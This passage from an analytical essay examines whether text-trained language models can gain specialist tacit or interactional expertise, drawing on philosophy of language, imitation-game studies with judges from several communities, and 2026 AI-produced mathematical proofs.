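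Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property. Budding replies that language models represent similar inputs by nearby points in a mathematical space, and that this nearness can send them through the same mechanism, as an identical property would. This change seems reasonable, though nearness is a matter of degree, so tacit knowledge would become a matter of degree too.

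Budding cites as evidence experiments by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a stored association so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most rewordings and left most unrelated facts unchanged. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored, so it is unclear where the common mechanism is.

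Davies and Collins mean different things by "tacit". The location of the Eiffel Tower is explicit knowledge for Collins because it is in guidebooks, but for Davies it is tacit in GPT-J because of how the network stores it. Budding has therefore not shown that models learn what experts leave unsaid. The argument does answer the objection that a system must contain written rules to follow unwritten ones.

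It also suggests an experiment on Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, which gravitational-wave physicists ignored. Researchers could find a model that dismisses the paper and edit the mechanism that produces the dismissal. If the model had only memorized that physicists ignored this paper, the edit should not change its judgements of other papers. If it had learned something like the physicists' norm, its judgements of similar papers should change too.

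### What a model learned from expert tutors

The best direct evidence that a model can extract unstated knowledge comes from maths teaching. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* used excerpts from online tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had written what they would have said instead.

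The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of these excerpts, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead the child to the error. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step scheme that an earlier team had based on interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write two more lists, one without any excerpts and one from the excerpts but limited to three steps.

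Then 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring, most of them using one of these guides, replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of experts who had answered the same children.

| Guidance that the novices received | Gap between experts and novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
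| GPT-4o's list, written without the excerpts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, written from the excerpts | 0.46 |
| The scheme from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, written from the excerpts | −0.09 |

The eight steps outperformed the experts' own account by about half a point, a statistically significant difference. The results did not establish that the novices had become as good as experts, because the gap between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.61.

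Most of the advantage over the experts' scheme was in how caring the replies were. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The second of the eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies from novices who had this list opened with something like "Good try". The experts' scheme lists encouragement as only one of about ten options. The novices therefore mostly gained a habit that ordinary teaching advice recommends. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, two general guides from university websites worked about as well overall as the eight steps. The eight steps produced more useful replies than either guide, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, which suggests that the model had also extracted something specific to maths.

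Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the results, although the pattern was similar when xAI's Grok did the marking. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether any child learned more maths. The novices also saw only one version of each guide, so some of the differences may come from its wording.

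The more serious limit for the view that text is enough is the kind of text involved. The excerpts showed an expert and a novice responding to the same mistake, which makes it fairly easy to find what the expert does differently, but ordinary writing rarely contains such pairs. Tutoring by text message also consists entirely of words, so the transcript is a complete record of what the tutor did. A transcript from a laser laboratory in 1971 would have shown where the capacitor went only if someone had mentioned it.

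### The octopus

The main philosophical objection is that a model can never learn what words mean by predicting them. Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. A model trained only on text is given only *e*, and they argue that no amount of text will supply *i*.

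They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It copes with small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, but the octopus can only send vague praise because it has never come across a coconut or a rope. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

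The octopus could not build the catapult, but interactional expertise requires only sensible suggestions. On that point, Bender and Koller made a prediction that researchers could check. They asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue "Three plus five equals". None of its five attempts gave eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. They also gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and one reply began by advising A to punch the bear with a stick. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried similar prompts on GPT-3, which had also learned only from text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

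Bender replied that the examples were meant to show what is missing from a model's training, not to serve as tests. *To Dissect an Octopus* observes that this leaves only a weak claim about behaviour, that some sufficiently searching conversation would expose the model. Even if this is true, it is of little help to an overseer, who needs to know which questions to ask.

Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But that is true only if the octopus can't generalize. People learn to add without memorizing every possible sum, though there are infinitely many of those too.

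Other critics dispute the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a word depends largely on its relations to other concepts. People understand "postage stamp" through its relations to payment, letters and delivery, so they would recognize a stamp made of glass or one that existed only online. Text is full of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but they don't accept that it lacks the whole concept.

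Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer a different reply. In their example, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so the name refers to Peano even though Luke knows nothing true about his work. This is because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words might refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of that community.

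This makes membership important again, though in a much weaker sense than Collins's, since Luke joined by reading one sentence. It also shows that reference has little to do with expertise, because Luke successfully refers to Peano while being wrong about him. Similarly, most people can talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, because they rely on tree experts to distinguish them.

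The sceptics include Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), who argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window" has a definite meaning only if the speaker intends either the animal or the sports equipment, and that models have no such intentions. But they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, so an overseer could agree with them and still find the model useful. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

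### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Supporters of the argument from prediction should accept that it has a limit. If two laboratories worked differently but wrote exactly the same things, reading could not reveal which was which. So each side's predictions about a field with important unwritten knowledge depend on whether that knowledge affects the writing or follows from it.

| Unwritten knowledge | If text is enough | If Collins is right |
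|---|---|---|
| A norm that affects what specialists write, such as whom they take seriously | A model applies the norm to new papers | A model copes with papers that people have discussed and misjudges new ones |
| A detail that follows from published science, such as the need for a short wire in the laser | A model that reasons well can work it out | A model gives the textbook account and omits the detail |
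| A detail that neither affects the writing nor follows from it | A model misses it | A model misses it, but a visitor to the laboratory may pick it up |

Bender and Koller would expect a text-only model to go wrong eventually in all three cases, but their argument doesn't say how soon.

The laser would make a good test of the second case. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970, show it a description of the circuit, and ask why a laser built that way keeps producing arcs. The theory of inductance was already in the textbooks. If the model suggested shortening the wire, it would have worked out from text alone what British laboratories learned through visits and telephone calls. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from that period, so the model might be too weak. Testing current models would avoid this problem. Laboratories could list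 details that they pass on to visitors but have never published, and researchers could count how many a model works out from the published papers alone.

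## Language models judged by insiders

A language model can take the pretender's place in an imitation game without any change to the rules. Most researchers who have tried this tested whether a model could pass simply as a person. A few tested whether it could pass as a member of a narrower group, such as Finns or rock climbers, which is closer to the question of expertise. The general tests are still useful because they show how much the result depends on the model's instructions and on what the judges expect of machines.

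### Passing as anybody

Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each of 1,023 games, a judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person.

The models played under one of two prompts. The shorter one told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The longer one added the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the person.

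| Machine | Students as judges | Online workers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18 | 27 |

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success, though it only told the model what sort of person to sound like and taught it nothing new about people. More time didn't help the judges. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, judges took GPT-5 with the persona for the person 59 percent of the time, and ELIZA 17 percent. Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older models more than 90 percent of the time, so the choice of model and prompt can reverse the result.

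These judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a respondent not knowing something a machine would have known. A model therefore has to hide most of its knowledge to pass as anybody, so doing this well is poor evidence that it could pass as a physicist, which requires displaying knowledge.

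GPT-4.5 was also not quite indistinguishable from a person. Judges chose it over the real person in 73 percent of games overall, giving an identification ratio of −0.46 if every verdict counts regardless of confidence. Judges who were only guessing would not have favoured the machine so heavily. They noticed a difference but misread it, and Jones and Bergen accept that someone could call this a failure.

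Every machine in the table fooled the students less often than it fooled the online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students have more in common with one another and could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. If so, even a loose community gives its members some advantage as judges, though the two groups also differed in age and in the questions they preferred.

### Passing as a Finn

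In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finland to be harder for a model because Finnish makes up little of the training data and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it difficult to pass as majority Finns in an earlier imitation game.

Thirty-six people played online in Finnish in May 2026, each judging one game and answering questions in another. The judges asked whatever they liked, about five questions on average, and compared a person's answers with those of ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had the model write its own persona prompt, to keep their ideas out of it. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and never answers in lists. The researchers also told the model roughly how long the person's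 answer was, so that length would not give it away.

Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the identification ratio was 1 ÷ 36, or 0.03. This did not differ significantly from 0, so the model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance.

That criterion is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. Each verdict scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if undecided, and these scores had a standard deviation of 0.97. Dividing by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 0.16, and so a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The Cardiff group got a ratio of 0.33 when people with normal colour vision posed as colour-blind, and treated it as a case of judges catching pretenders. The Finnish verdicts are consistent with a model that was just as easy to catch. (The comparison is rough, because the Finnish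 study counted only the lowest of four confidence levels as undecided and the Cardiff group counted the lowest two.)

The judges also gave a verdict after each question, and these verdicts narrow the range. The judges' average verdicts had a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.53, which gives an interval from about −0.21 to 0.15. So Finns probably had no large advantage in judging single answers, but they may have had a small one. The study had no weak pretender like ELIZA, so it can't show that these judges would have caught any pretender.

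Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts on single questions by what the judge had relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Beliefs about what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
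| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The respondents' writing style badly misled the judges. In one game that Segersven and Henttonen use as an example, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent wrote, with a missing comma and a slangy verb form, that they shouldn't worry so much about what others thought. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly chose the first respondent as the person because of the writing style.

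In 23 verdicts, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that an answer came from a person. Two of these verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided, a ratio of −0.57, compared with 0.06 in the other 155 verdicts. The answers were distinguishable in this respect, because the one that struck judges as more colloquial usually came from the model. A judge who knew this could have reversed the rule and done well.

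In earlier games with human pretenders, language had consistently been the most accurate cue, because outsiders got the local way of speaking wrong. ChatGPT evidently learned colloquial Finnish well enough to mislead judges who relied on this cue, without having grown up among Finns. This challenges Collins's account, in which people acquire a native language and its everyday culture by living with others. But more people write about everyday culture than about anything else, so a model could learn it well and still pick up very little of what a few hundred specialists tell one another.

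### Climbers and programmers

There is less evidence for narrower groups. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a pilot study in which rock climbers asked any question they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk, including slang and factual knowledge, but fell short in one, experiential knowledge, particularly of the body. What it wrote about fear and the discipline of training was unconvincing.

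Dreyfus would have expected this failure, since ChatGPT-4 had never been frightened on a rock face. Collins could answer that it had never spent time with climbers either. Someone who has never climbed but has lived with a climber for twenty years has heard a great deal about fear and training. If such a person passed where the model failed, the model's lack of time with climbers would be the more likely explanation. If both failed in the same way, their lack of climbing experience would be more likely. The pilot compared climbers only with the model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

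Other games give less reason to think that questions about bodily experience expose a model. In Jones and Bergen's study, such questions were among the least effective, perhaps because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. The Finnish judges who looked for signs of a body did no better than chance, though they gave only 14 verdicts. Climbers may be better at judging descriptions of fear on a rock face than people in general are at judging descriptions of a windy day. ChatGPT-4 was also older than the models in the other two studies, and its developers had trained it to be helpful and balanced, which may make any account it gives of fear sound flat.

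A game with professional programmers shows how hard it is to separate expertise from style. In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila report an exchange in which the judge asked what the respondents did when stuck on a task. The model listed sensible steps, from checking error messages to asking colleagues or the community. The human programmer wrote that it depended on the problem, and that if really stuck they would ask a colleague they thought knew about the topic.

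The judge correctly picked the second answer and gave two reasons. One, that this answer reflected how much programming problems vary, is at least partly a judgement about programming. The other was that the commas in the first answer made it read like a list, which a single line in the prompt could have prevented. The judge did not mention that the human programmer would choose whom to ask, although that shows a little domain-specific discrimination.

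*What Sets Us Apart?* (Segersven, 2024) summarizes a four-year project that plans to run games with climbers, vegans and scientists to explore embodiment, morality and tacit knowledge. Laypeople and models will both pose as members of these groups. The games with scientists should be the most useful to an overseer, and the laypeople would provide the control that the Finnish study lacked.

### Passing as a particular friend

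Collins and Thorne suggested that a model might do better if it could learn from a community's private conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose games between human impersonators and their targets were described earlier, came close to trying this with a much smaller community, one person's friends. They built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors by combining a language model with a searchable archive of ten years of the author's messages.

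Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues served as judges. When the system competed with a friend who was also impersonating the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the 95 percent interval for the second runs from about 43 to 82 percent.

The comparison with human impersonators is still useful. Judges who can't tell a model from the real person might be poor judges, but if they also prefer the model to a friend who has known the person for years, the model is at least outperforming someone with the relevant experience.

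A related experiment in the same paper, the Individual Turing Test, also drew on a decade of one person's private messages. Acquaintances and strangers ranked possible replies by how likely that person was to have written them. The models' imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. So an imitation's success can depend heavily on how well the judges know what it imitates, as it did in Collins's second test.

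### Two questions about gravitational waves

The physics questions in *Large language models eroding science understanding* are closer to specialist expertise. Collins put both to a range of models.

The first was about the "breathing" gravitational wave from the 2005 game. Both human respondents had thought an interferometer could detect it, at least in some circumstances.

Most of the models only described how detectors like LIGO work. Some said the wave would be undetectable. Others made suggestions that ignored basic facts about the experiment, such as that nobody can turn a detector with arms kilometres long or know in advance when and from where a wave will arrive. Collins and his co-authors attribute this to the models' lack of a worldview that comes from working with the experiment.

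The second prompt described an impossible discovery. It said that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked the model to write up the finding for a physics journal. There are two things wrong with this:

- **The neutron star is too heavy.** Above about 2.5 solar masses, a neutron star can't support itself against its own gravity. Only one or two models noticed.
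- **The signal is too low for LIGO.** The waves from two such objects rise in frequency as they approach each other. Just before the final plunge, the frequency in hertz is roughly 4,400 divided by the total mass in solar masses, which here is about 4. LIGO detects very little below 10 hertz, and its bank of calculated waveforms contains nothing to match such a system. No model noticed.

Neither fact is tacit. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, and physicists have published LIGO's frequency range many times. The models therefore failed because they didn't apply published knowledge to a claim that called for it, not because they lacked something that only insiders tell one another. Collins could reply that talking with specialists is how people learn which facts to apply, as he did when he asked Barish about power recycling.

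The prompt also made it harder for the models to object, because it asked for a paper rather than an opinion. As with the goat question, a follow-up question could show whether a model had noticed the problem but not mentioned it.

The researchers did not give the prompts to any humans for comparison, such as astronomers or sociologists who had spent a year among physicists, and they knew that the answers they were assessing came from machines. They do not name the models used in these trials, though they used GPT-5.1 for a separate demonstration in the same article. They concede that the prompts took considerable expertise to write and that the poor answers are perhaps "not so surprising after all".

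The questions and their answers have now been published, so a fair repeat would need new impossible discoveries, preferably mixed with real ones to prevent a model from succeeding by doubting everything.

### A test that would settle more

A better test of interactional expertise would start with judges who are active members of the specialism, because people outside it judge other things. The Decoder's *ChatGPT passes Turing test for psychotherapy, study says* reports two studies in which participants rated AI advice above advice from people. In one of them, participants could not reliably tell AI advice from human advice, yet 77 percent said they would rather get advice from a human. People who might receive advice can say whether they like it, but therapists should judge whether a competent therapist would have given it.

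The judges also need to know what current models can do. The Finns could have avoided their mistake about slang with a few practice rounds in which they learned the right answer after each verdict. Without such practice, the results of a test of the model's expertise depend partly on the judges' beliefs about AI.

Judges should question the respondents directly. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who read transcripts of conversations with a person or a machine were less accurate at telling which was which than the judges who had held the conversations. The readers did worse than chance overall. This strengthens the doubt about Collins's first game, whose nine judges were also readers.

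Someone with no other role in the game should rewrite all the answers in the same plain style before the judges see them. Otherwise a specialist may identify the model from its punctuation, or mistake it for a human because it uses slang. The editor must not change the technical content or any hesitation about it.

The questions should go beyond what anyone can look up. Some could cover the unpublished know-how that laboratories pass on to visitors, or which recent preprints are worth reading. A few should contain a false premise, like the 1,000-solar-mass black hole. The experimenters would have to keep all the questions out of later training data. The platform Segersven and Henttonen used already does this, because the model's provider does not train on what players type.

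The choice of pretenders determines what the results can prove.

| Pretender | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| A leading current model | How good the systems are that overseers actually use |
| A strictly language-only model | Whether text alone can be enough |
| People who have spent years with the specialists but never done the work | Whether a model matches human interactional experts |
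| Scientists from another field who have only read the literature | How far reading takes a person |
| A small, old model | Whether the judges can catch anyone |

The third row is the most important for the dispute between Collins and his critics. If specialists caught both the model and someone like Collins half the time, the model would have failed to pass as a physicist but would still have as much interactional expertise as a person who had gained it by immersion.

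Such a comparison takes many judges. Suppose the experimenters decide that a gap of 0.2 between the identification ratios of the model and the human interactional experts would matter, and they want an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gap that large if none exists, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the verdicts vary as much as the final ones in Finland did, they need about 400 judges who each face both kinds of pretender. The average of the roughly five verdicts in each game varied less, and using it would reduce the number to about 120. Few specialisms could spare that many people, but accepting a gap of 0.3 would reduce it further, to a little over 50.

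A longer test might reveal more than a larger one. Pantsar proposes introducing an AI system into a human community and counting it as successful if people still haven't identified it after a sufficient number of interactions. In a scientific collaboration, this could mean weeks of emails about problems the members were currently working on. The model would have to keep up with changes in the field and with who was arguing with whom, which Collins could no longer do by 2015. The members would have to agree beforehand to having an unidentified machine among them, and the organizers would need to keep its suggestions from influencing decisions about the real detector.

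Specialists should mark every answer for correctness, separately from guessing who wrote it. An overseer can safely use a model that physicists immediately identify as a machine, as long as its answers are right, but may be harmed by one that passes while making mistakes. Collins, for example, passed his second test despite giving an outdated answer about gravity gradients.

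## Which domains text-trained models can master

An imitation game tests only talk, and in mathematics AI systems have gone well beyond talk. In 2026 they proved conjectures that specialists had pursued for decades, although some of the resulting papers read nothing like a specialist's. In other fields they still mostly advise the people who do the work. Three features of a task may explain the difference:

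- The practice is symbolic, meaning that the work consists of producing words, equations or code. A surgeon's description of a cut is not a cut, but a mathematician's written proof is the proof.
- Checking is cheap. If a person or program can quickly tell whether a result is right, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work, both in training and afterwards.
- The decisive know-how is written down, so a model can learn from text what separates good work from bad.

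Tasks within a single field can differ widely in how many of the three features they have. Calculating the waveform of two merging black holes has all three, while tracking down unexplained noise in a real detector has hardly any. The list was drawn up after most of the results below were known, so it should fit them reasonably well. A harder test is whether it also explains where models fail within a field they seem to have mastered.

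### An algorithm made from old parts

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps, and nobody had lowered the exponent in decades of trying. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could, and used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps.

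*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent would save about 1 percent of the steps, but the algorithm's enormous hidden overhead would wipe out that saving. The result matters because experts had believed that no such algorithm existed.

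The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The full product has *N*² entries, but only about one in √*D* of them is wanted. Working out each wanted entry separately takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and computing the whole product takes at least *N*² steps just to write it down. The new method takes about *N*² ÷ *D*^0.063, in three stages:

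1. It cuts the tables into blocks and multiplies them with a procedure that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The procedure branches like a tree, with the multiplications at the tips.
2. It follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry.
3. Because many wanted entries share the same tips, the number of tips it has to visit stays well below *N*².

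Earlier researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into a table problem of this kind, in order to prove that the table problem was hard. When the table problem turned out to be easier than they thought, the same translations gave faster ways to solve the two original problems.

All the main ingredients had been published, the oldest 45 years earlier, but nobody had written down that Schönhage's identity was the one to use. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

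Several other results of 2026 fit this description. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that the proof connected old concepts, though mathematicians had expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who with Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

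The blog post *faking versus making* applies Collins's distinction between interactional and contributory expertise to language models. It compares their mathematical successes to Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality, in which a sudden connection revealed something already implicit in the literature. Its author guesses that the distinction matters less in mathematics, where a system can reason from what it has read to something new, than in fields where authorities disagree and results may soon be overturned.

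### A proof that looked like a crank's

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits this description less well. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems known. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the text messages she sent on the evening OpenAI released a proof.

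Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It invoked earlier work without explaining how that work got around known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. Its central construction was a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those specialists had been using.

Gravitational-wave physicists gave similar reasons for ignoring the fringe paper that Collins sent them, citing its odd pattern of citations and a claim that seemed to ignore what everyone knew. A complexity theorist who relied on such signs might have dismissed a correct proof of one of the field's central conjectures. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and this helped prevent its dismissal.

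People usually become fluent in a field's language before they contribute to the field, which is the order on Collins and Evans's ladder. A doctoral student learns to talk like a complexity theorist well before proving anything that other complexity theorists want. OpenAI's system contributed before it was fluent, in a paper that no insider would have written.

The system may still have been able to talk like an insider. When Moshkovitz asked an AI model called Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it answered by combining claims scattered across the paper, as a helpful colleague might have done. The paper's style may reflect how OpenAI produced it more than what models can do when someone asks for an explanation.

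Models have also done some of a referee's work, which Collins's imitation games excluded by banning mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft, posted in November by the mathematician Ravi Vakil, that offered a proof Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One specialist had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in the proof with the help of AI models.

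People still supplied most of the judgement about what was worth proving. They had posed the famous conjectures and spent decades establishing why they mattered. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that an earlier batch of AI results reached problems in his own area, whose importance he felt "in my bones". A model given such a problem in a prompt can contribute without that feeling or domain-specific discrimination, because the people who chose the problem have already exercised that discrimination.

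There is at least one partial exception. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis in an earlier attempt, failed to resolve it but produced a new result. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Recognizing that a failed attempt contains something publishable takes some sense of what a field values, though a single case can't show how reliable that sense is.

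### Is mathematics hypernormal?

Collins and Thorne predicted that machines would contribute new knowledge only in domains close to hypernormal, where practitioners have almost nothing left to dispute. Collins and Thorne describe progress there as solving many set puzzles, which is "limited by time and resources only" and requires no creativity or persuasion.

Research mathematics resembles this in one respect. A conjecture is a set puzzle, and mathematicians agree on what would solve it. But 3SUM required more than time and resources, because the experts' usual methods were not enough. Specialists also disagreed about what to expect. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Another of OpenAI's October results answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and most specialists had expected the opposite answer.

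Collins and Thorne could reply that they meant machines that learn to win games with fixed rules, and that mathematics is such a game. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison is only partly right, because the rules of chess fix which moves a player may make, while the rules of mathematics settle only whether an argument is valid. A mathematician may introduce a new kind of object at any point, as the Unique Games proof did with its code.

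Even that much is fixed only when somebody writes the proof formally. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that the proofs people write are full of gaps and tacit assumptions, which readers fill in from their community's background knowledge. On this account, ordinary mathematics depends on the kind of knowledge that Collins thinks outsiders lack. A proof in Lean spells out every step, so a system can submit one without having learned what mathematicians usually leave unsaid.

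Research mathematics is not hypernormal by the 2023 paper's criteria, such as whether colleagues can easily swap jobs, and the prediction has failed. A narrower prediction still holds, that machines will contribute where a fixed standard settles whether a contribution is good without anyone consulting the community. Such a standard makes contributions easy to check, and a field can have one even when its members disagree about methods and which ideas look promising.

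### Solving a problem without understanding it

The year's most famous result also shows most clearly what models have not yet mastered. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

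Nobody has read the whole proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

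Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, had warned of this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it until a student could learn it from a textbook. They feared that a stream of results without this process would harm the field, and that ideas from AI would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians took care of them.

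Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This is a fair precedent for a proof that no one person understands, but a weaker one for a proof that nobody understands at all, because mathematicians wrote and read every part of the classification.

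The lack of understanding need not last. Specialists had worked out much of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote their main section for readers with no background in the subject, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how far people have "digested" them. One has a human-readable proof, one has a readable draft that needs more work, and the third, the Riemann hypothesis, has only Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in that proof.

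The three features help to explain why models have progressed further at proving than at explaining. Both tasks are symbolic and draw on a large literature. But Lean can check a proof of any length, while nobody has a program that can tell whether an explanation would enlighten a number theorist, so a system can practise proving far more easily than explaining. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. If mathematicians also agreed on how to score such explanations, developers might be able to train models to write them.

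An overseer doesn't need the explanation to know whether a theorem is true, but does need it to adapt the idea to a slightly different problem or to judge which conjectures have become more plausible.

### What text supplied

These results are weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone. Leading models are trained on graded practice as well as text, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not separated how much each contributes to the models' proofs. Tools also matter, because a system that writes proofs in Lean can detect a wrong step immediately and try another.

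The amount of human guidance varied. Torres summarizes reporting by Quanta Magazine that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months, repeatedly steering it as only an expert could. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Claude's share of the work grew over time. The October results are better evidence that a system can contribute without being a member of the community, because a member guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

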